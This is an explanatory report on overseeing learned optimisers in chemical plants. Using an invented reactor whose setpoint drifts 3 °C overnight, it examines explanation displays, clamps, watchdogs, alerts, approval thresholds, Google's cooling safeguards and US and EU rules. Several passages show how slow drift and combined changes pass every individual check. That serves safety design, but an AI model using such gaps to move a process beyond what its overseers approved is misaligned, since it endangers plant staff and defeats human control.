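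Klößner and colleagues have so far tested the method only on simulated users. The program often highlighted critical events and removed the highlight once the simulated user had looked, but it missed some events it should have highlighted. A more basic weakness is that the method assumes anyone who looks at a reading knows its value. The marine engineers in the engine-room experiment looked at the fault indicators and still failed to report some of the changes. If the reactor's operator glanced at the setpoint at 5:00 am without taking it in, the program would treat the drift as known and stop drawing attention to it. Klößner and colleagues plan tests with real users, which should show how often this happens.

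### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

The calculation behind a predictive controller's adjustments shows the reasons for them, because it includes the limits the controller has reached and the value assigned to each variable. A neural network has no such list, so engineers often explain its output by changing one input at a time and recording the effect, though this explanation can be incomplete.

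Suppose a learned optimiser raises a reactor's setpoint from 100 °C to 103 °C only when the product price is high and the feed is unusually pure. With a normal price, the setpoint would have stayed at 100 °C, so the price seems to account for all 3 °C. By the same test, the feed also seems to account for all 3 °C, and the two explanations add up to 6 °C. The Shapley method, a common way to divide credit between inputs, would assign 1.5 °C to each. If a display mentioned only the price, the explanation would seem sensible, but the operator would be surprised when the setpoint dropped after a change of feed.

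Limiting what the network decides can reduce the problem. Brandner and Lucia, for example, had their learning program fill in the values of an ordinary operating recipe, which an engineer could read and check without knowing how the program arrived at them.

An accurate account of the optimiser's calculation can still be wrong about the plant. Elnawawi describes an example from the Burnaby refinery, where software estimates how much light hydrocarbon remains in the liquid leaving a distillation column, and a gas analyser supplies a correction. When the analyser goes offline, an operator has to remove the correction by hand. If the operator forgets, the estimate can drift to its limit, and the controller will start moving other variables to compensate. A display of active constraints would then correctly show hydrocarbon content as the reason for these moves, even though the estimate itself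 is false.

People may also accept a wrong explanation because it agrees with what they already think. The MIT slides cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. No instrument showed the coolant level directly, and the operators believed that the valve was closed and the reactor held too much water. They discounted readings from other gauges that did not fit this belief and overrode an emergency pump. A confidently worded message from an optimiser could similarly reinforce a mistaken belief.

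Researchers have not settled how much explanation operators should get. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, examined whether people supervising uninhabited vehicles should choose how much information an automated adviser gives about its reasoning. For a plant, the more important test would include some deliberately wrong explanations. If operators accept those as readily as the correct ones, the display has increased their trust without helping them judge the optimiser.

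### A display for the reactor's drift

These findings suggest a small panel beside the ordinary temperature display. At 9:00 am it would contain the following values.

| Item | Value at 9:00 am |
|---|---|
| Starting setpoint | 100 °C, the last value a person approved |
| Present setpoint | 103 °C, up 3 °C since 6:15 pm |
| Margin left | 7 °C to the trip, or 10 to 14 minutes if cooling fails |
| Active constraint | Optimiser's upper limit, 103 °C |
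| Aim | Higher yield |
| Value without the optimiser | 100 °C if it had not run; 103 °C if switched off now |

The starting value has to stay fixed until a person approves a new one. If the panel reset it at the 6:00 am shift change, the day operator would see a rise of only 0.6 °C. Using the average setpoint over the previous 24 hours as the baseline would also hide the drift, but more slowly. The panel would show a rise of about 2.1 °C at 9:00 am and zero by 9:00 am the next day, although the reactor would still be at 103 °C.

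The last row needs two values because "without the optimiser" can mean two things. The first value is the temperature the reactor would have had if the optimiser had never run, which shows how much the optimiser has changed the temperature. The second is the temperature the reactor will have if the operator switches the optimiser off now. In this example the controller keeps the last setpoint it received, so switching off the optimiser stops the drift but does not reverse it. An operator who saw only the first value might switch off the optimiser and wrongly expect the temperature to fall.

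The panel would be most useful before the drift ended. At midnight the setpoint is 101.2 °C and no temperature limit is active yet. If the panel had access to the optimiser's plan, it could show that the setpoint would reach 103 °C at 9:00 am. The operator would then have nine hours to ask whether the shorter response time was acceptable. The Elucidator's plot of predicted values served a similar purpose, though a plot covering only the next hour would show a rise of 0.2 °C.

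A second line could deal with masking by comparing coolant demand with what a clean reactor would need. Suppose demand has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. A clean reactor at 103 °C needs about 74 per cent, so the higher temperature explains 14 of the 20 points. The other 6 could come from a loss of about 8 per cent of the wall's heat transfer, warmer cooling water or a faulty flow meter. The panel should label them "unexplained" and leave the diagnosis to a person, because a guess such as "fouling" might stop the operator from checking the meter.

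## Limits, alarms and approvals placed on the optimiser

Besides showing operators what the optimiser has done, engineers can restrict the setpoints it writes, so that the example reactor cannot drift from 100 °C to 103 °C overnight without someone's consent. They can limit the setpoint values and how fast the optimiser changes them, and require a person to approve larger changes.

### Clamps, rate limits and watchdogs

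A clamp is a fixed upper or lower limit on the values the control system will accept from the optimiser. The reactor already has one at 103 °C. The table shows what this clamp and some other invented limits would have done during the drift.

| Limit | Setting | Effect on the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | 103 °C | Stops it at 9:00 am, after the full 3 °C |
| Step limit | 0.1 °C per write | None, because each write is 0.05 °C |
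| Rate limit | 0.5 °C an hour | None, because the drift is 0.2 °C an hour |
| Rolling allowance | 1 °C in any 24 hours | Setpoint reaches 103 °C after 53 hours instead of 15 |
| Watchdog | No signal for 30 minutes | None, because the optimiser writes every 15 minutes |

The clamp works even if the optimiser's model is badly wrong. But it always permits 103 °C, even when the cooling wall is fouled or the better temperature controller is out of service.

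Separate clamps can also permit a bad combination of values. Suppose the optimiser may raise the reactor's feed rate by up to 10 per cent as well as its temperature. Suppose also that heat production rises in proportion to the feed and the wall has lost 20 per cent of its heat transfer. At 100 °C with the extra feed, the reactor needs 60 × 1.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 83 per cent of the maximum coolant flow. At 103 °C with the normal feed, it needs about 92 per cent. With both changes, it needs about 102 per cent, which the cooling system cannot deliver, although each value is within its clamp. To prevent this, engineers need a limit on coolant demand. They also need limits on valve position if the optimiser moves the valve directly, because a setpoint clamp then has no effect.

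Step and rate limits protect against a sudden bad write, such as one that follows a sensor fault or a software error. They protect poorly against slow drift, because an optimiser that respects them can still move the setpoint to the clamp. The rolling allowance is more useful because two day shifts could question the temperature before it reached 103 °C.

A watchdog is a separate timer or program that monitors a regular signal from the optimiser and switches the loop to a fallback if the signal stops. Some also respond when a write breaks a rule. Watchdogs don't help when the optimiser is working as designed, as the reactor's was all night.

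The fallback matters as much as the trigger. If the controller keeps its last setpoint, the reactor stays at 103 °C with nothing supervising it. The control system could instead lower the setpoint to 100 °C by 0.05 °C a minute. This would take an hour and avoid a sudden swing of the cooling valve. But a standard fallback can be wrong for a particular fault. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, lowering a drum's level setpoint during a leak made the trip happen more than 20 minutes sooner. Engineers therefore have to check each fallback value against the failures in the plant's hazard analysis.

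### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are a documented early case of a learned optimiser that moved from advice to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that Google and its AI company DeepMind built a recommendation system for cooling in 2016. Operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the data centres could save as much energy without the manual work.

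In the system that replaced it, software in the cloud takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the actions before carrying them out. With a new set of recommendations every five minutes, a person carrying them all out by hand would receive 288 sets a day.

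Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the chosen actions against a list of constraints the operators defined, and the local control system checks them again against its own list. The cloud software and the data centre stay in constant communication, and a monitor watches for broken constraints. If the AI breaks one, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

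The local check is valuable because it still works if the cloud software fails or somebody tampers with it. But two lists offer little extra protection if they have the same gap. If neither the optimiser nor the local system had a limit on the time between a cooling failure and the trip, both would accept 103 °C for the reactor. Engineers could add such a limit with one line of arithmetic:

highest setpoint = trip temperature − rate of rise × minutes required

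For a rise of 0.5 °C a minute and a requirement of 16 minutes, the highest setpoint is 110 − 0.5 × 16 = 102 °C. The accuracy of this limit depends on the assumed rate, which is higher when the reactor runs hotter.

The other mechanisms probably would not have stopped the reactor's drift either. A model's confidence is likely to be high for a step of 0.05 °C from a familiar temperature. The monitor would have detected no broken constraint, so it would not have triggered the fallback, and an operator who did not know about the drift would have had no reason to use the override.

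Google also deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. Of Google's precautions, this is the most relevant to drift. Even so, Gamble and Gao report company figures showing that the improvement over past performance grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. They also quote an operator who was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. That was a good move, but it shows that an optimiser can find an operating point its supervisors did not expect, even inside a narrow range.

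Google intended to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao wrote only months after the launch, so their account doesn't cover how that went or how reliable the system was over several years. Elsewhere, closed-loop control has since moved to more hazardous processes, including the ENEOS distillation column and the gas-treatment unit at Fadhili. An overheated data centre mainly threatens its servers and the services that run on them, while the Fadhili unit handles highly toxic gas. Google's experience is therefore limited evidence of whether the same safeguards are enough at Fadhili.

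### Alerts on the optimiser's behaviour

Ordinary alarms monitor the plant, but engineers can also set alerts on the optimiser. Google's monitor checked for broken constraints. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends safe operating bounds that can reveal drift in an AI system, and thresholds at which a plant should return to non-AI control. Its example of a maintenance system uses statistical process control to detect outliers in the AI's predictions. Neither source specifies how far an optimiser may move a setpoint before someone should be alerted.

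The alerts in the next table are an illustration for the invented reactor, not a published standard.

| Alert | Threshold | When it sounds | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total displacement | 1.5 °C from the approved 100 °C | 1:30 am, after 30 writes | Control-room operator |
| Time at the clamp | 4 hours at 103 °C | 1:00 pm | Process engineer |
| Controller effort | Coolant demand above 80% for 2 hours | Not during the drift | Operator and maintenance team |

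The displacement alert sounds after 7.5 hours, halfway through the drift, when the reactor is at 101.5 °C. If the cooling then failed and the temperature rose by 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor would reach its trip temperature in 17 minutes. Engineers who decide that operators need at least 17 minutes could work backwards to a permitted displacement of 110 − 0.5 × 17 − 100 = 1.5 °C. A threshold of 0.5 °C would bring the alert forward to 8:30 pm, and one of 2.5 °C would delay it until 6:30 am, when a new shift has just taken over.

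A displacement alert always reports a real change, because a setpoint changes only when a person or program changes it. Temperature alarms, by contrast, often sound falsely because measurements fluctuate. A displacement alert can still be a nuisance if the change is routine. If the optimiser raised the reactor's temperature setpoint by 1 °C every day when the product price was high and lowered it each night, a 0.5 °C threshold would produce an alert every day, while a 1.5 °C threshold would produce none.

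The reference, like the starting value on the display panel, should stay fixed until someone authorised to approve a new operating temperature changes it. If silencing the message at 1:30 am reset the reference to 101.5 °C, the next alert would not come until 103 °C.

Time at the clamp is harder to interpret. The optimiser would move the setpoint further if the clamp allowed it, which may mean that the limit is costing the plant money or that the model is wrong about what lies beyond it. But the most profitable setting is usually at a limit, so a good optimiser will operate there much of the time. Operators who received frequent alerts about this would soon ignore them. An engineer could make better use of a daily figure for time at the clamp, especially before deciding whether to raise it.

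The effort alert is meant to detect masking. At 103 °C a clean reactor needs about 74 per cent of the maximum coolant flow, so demand passes 80 per cent once the wall has lost about 8 per cent of its heat transfer. At 100 °C, demand would not pass 80 per cent until the wall had lost 25 per cent. The two-hour delay reduces false alerts. In Vyas and Mercangöz's test, 40 minutes of warmer cooling water raised a valve from 60 to 69 per cent. The same proportional rise would take the reactor's demand from 74 to about 85 per cent, but the alert would not sound unless the warm spell lasted two hours. It might last that long on a hot summer's day, so the alert message should include the cooling-water temperature. The plant needs its ordinary alarms for a sudden pump failure, which requires a response in less than two hours.

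Each alert also needs a response. For the displacement alert, the operator might check that the standby cooling pump is available and hold the optimiser at 101.5 °C until an engineer has reviewed the change. An alert without such a response belongs in a separate list from the alarms. CISA warns that erroneous alarms from AI systems can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. In its fictional plant, AI alarms must be rare and include enough context for someone to act.

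### When an adjustment counts as a change

Process plants already have a procedure for approving changes, called management of change. The US federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires it of employers whose processes involve listed chemicals above threshold quantities or, with some exceptions, at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one location.

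These employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the procedures that need rewriting, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. They must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification.

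The rule's management-of-change paragraph does not mention setpoints. A non-mandatory appendix explains that operators need flexibility to maintain safe operation within established parameters, such as temperature ranges and pressure limits, and that any operation outside them requires review and approval. Similarly, the insurer AXA XL's *Property Risk Consulting Guidelines* class a shift in product purity as a replacement in kind if it stays within the operating limits and as a change if it goes outside them.

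Suppose the reactor's written procedure permits a range of 95 to 103 °C. The optimiser's 60 writes all stay within that range, so on this reading neither the individual writes nor their total needs approval. A single jump from 100 °C to 103 °C would also be exempt, so the legal exemption does not depend on the size of the steps. Small steps matter because of how people behave. An engineer who wanted to run the reactor permanently at 103 °C would probably have to suggest it to colleagues, one of whom might ask about the cooling, whereas the optimiser gets there without anyone proposing it.

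The appendix also supports a stricter reading. Among the process technology changes subject to management of change, it lists "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality", which exactly describes the reactor's drift. The flexibility it describes is for maintaining safe operation, not for raising yield. An inspector could reasonably argue that a new normal temperature is a change even within the permitted range. Most plants will probably rely on the range to avoid reviewing every routine production adjustment.

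The rule applies much more clearly to the optimiser's installation and its limits. The appendix includes computer program revisions and changes to alarms and interlocks, so connecting the optimiser, retraining its model and raising its clamp from 101 °C to 103 °C should all go through review. The review of the clamp is the best chance to prevent the problem. The reviewers should treat 103 °C as the temperature at which the reactor will run every day, with 10 to 14 minutes between a cooling failure and the trip. If they assume the reactor will reach 103 °C only occasionally, the operation they approve will differ from how the plant actually runs. A controller that keeps learning while in service is harder to fit into this procedure, because its program changes with every update.

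Other parts of the rule could reveal the drift later. Employers must certify each year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, and must revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. If the procedure lists 100 °C as the normal temperature, the annual check should reveal the difference, but by then the reactor may have run at 103 °C for most of a year.

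### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies addresses AI in control systems much more directly than the American rule. It advises owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that with such systems "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

The guidance does not require approval for each action. Where an AI system updates control logic, the guidance suggests creating points for human intervention through safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. If a system only makes recommendations, operators and engineers can put them through the plant's existing change-management process. Evonik Oxeno's dashboard would count as a system that only makes recommendations, while the reactor's optimiser is closer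 to one that updates control logic.

CISA also wants every AI-enabled process to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should add the AI's possible failures, and the steps for bypassing it, to their existing safety and emergency procedures. They should also keep operators practised in manual control, since people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails.

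To keep attackers out, the agencies recommend designs that push data out of the control network without giving AI systems persistent access into it. This is hard to combine with closed-loop optimisation, because an optimiser needs access to the control network to write setpoints. Google's design sent its instructions from the cloud. Running the optimiser on a computer inside the plant, as Yokogawa does, avoids a permanent link to an outside service, but the connection to the controllers still needs protection.

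The guidance is voluntary. It also lets each plant set its own thresholds, so an owner could follow it fully and still allow the reactor's drift.

### European rules on oversight and machinery

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. For the reactor, an override would have to switch off the optimiser and also lower the setpoint.

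Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with the record-keeping duty in Article 12, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A supplier could therefore sell the same model of optimiser for years without meeting Article 14.

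Many optimisers may never have to meet this requirement, because they may not count as safety components. The 2026 regulation redefined that term to cover components intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. According to its introductory text, a system intended solely for performance optimisation or automation has no such purpose, which seems to exclude the reactor's optimiser. A predictive-maintenance model that slows a pump to prevent damage is harder to classify.

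Under the second part of the definition, a component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. An optimiser that sent the reactor a wildly wrong setpoint might meet this test, although its supplier could argue that the clamp and the trip remove the danger. The overnight drift is harder to fit under the test because nothing failed or malfunctioned. Even a safety component is high-risk only in certain settings, such as when it is used in the supply of gas or electricity, or in a product that requires outside assessment.

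The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, mainly binds the manufacturers of machines such as pumps and compressors. According to the European Parliament, it requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and of machinery with such systems built in, where they ensure safety functions. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. A controller that keeps learning in service seems to fit the phrase, but it is less clear whether a network that engineers trained once and then froze also does. An optimiser that only raises yield falls outside the requirement either way, because it does not ensure a safety function.

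The same EU regulation has stricter rules for driverless vehicles and other autonomous mobile machinery. These machines must alert their supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that need intervention, and they must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. These rules are close to what a closed-loop optimiser needs, but they don't cover software that changes setpoints.

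The 2026 changes also moved most high-risk AI duties for machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write new requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, including human oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, but the regulation's general safety requirements still apply.

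| Text | Legal force | Whom it covers | The reactor's drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 CFR 1910.119 | Binding | US employers with hazardous processes above set quantities | Covers the optimiser's installation and clamp, but probably not writes within the range |
| Joint guidance, December 2025 | Voluntary | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Recommends thresholds but sets none |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU | Probably outside it |
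| Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | Mainly manufacturers of machinery sold in the EU | Probably outside it |

### Approving every write or only the large ones

Requiring a person to approve every write, which amounts to advisory mode, could take hours of operators' time each day, though it might seem the safest rule. The reactor's optimiser makes up to 96 writes a day. If each took a minute to judge, approvals would take up to 96 minutes a day for one loop and 16 hours for ten. Google's operators complained about this kind of work.

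Requiring approval for every write would also be a weak safeguard against drift. The operator would have to decide 60 times whether the reactor could safely run 0.05 °C warmer, and would reasonably say yes each time, without anyone considering whether it should run 3 °C hotter.

Under approval by threshold, the optimiser can move the setpoint freely within 1.5 °C of the approved reference, but must stop there until someone approves a larger change. At 1:30 am the operator would leave the setpoint at 101.5 °C, and in the morning an engineer would decide whether 17 minutes, or fewer, is enough time to respond to a cooling failure. The delay would make little difference, because between 1:30 and 9:00 am the reactor would run on average only 0.75 °C cooler than the optimiser's target.

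Such a scheme could borrow from the American appendix, which accepts a checklist reviewed by an authorised person for a minor and well-understood change, so approval need not take long. The appendix also recommends time limits on temporary changes, which otherwise tend to become permanent. Each approval of a higher temperature could expire after, say, 30 days, and the setpoint would then ramp back to 100 °C unless an engineer had renewed the approval. Renewal would be a good time to check whether the cooling wall had fouled.

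Threshold approval has two weaknesses. The optimiser can hold the reactor at 101.45 °C indefinitely without review, so engineers should choose a threshold only if they would accept the reactor running just below it permanently. Several variables can also move at once, each by less than its own threshold. The earlier example of extra feed and a higher temperature shows why the plant should also set a threshold on something both changes affect, such as reserve cooling or minutes to the trip.

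Approving each change still makes sense where changes are few and hard to reverse, or where nobody yet knows how a new optimiser behaves. A plant might begin that way and later let the optimiser act without approval within a set range, as Google did. But whoever widens the range approves every operating point inside it, including those the optimiser has not yet tried.
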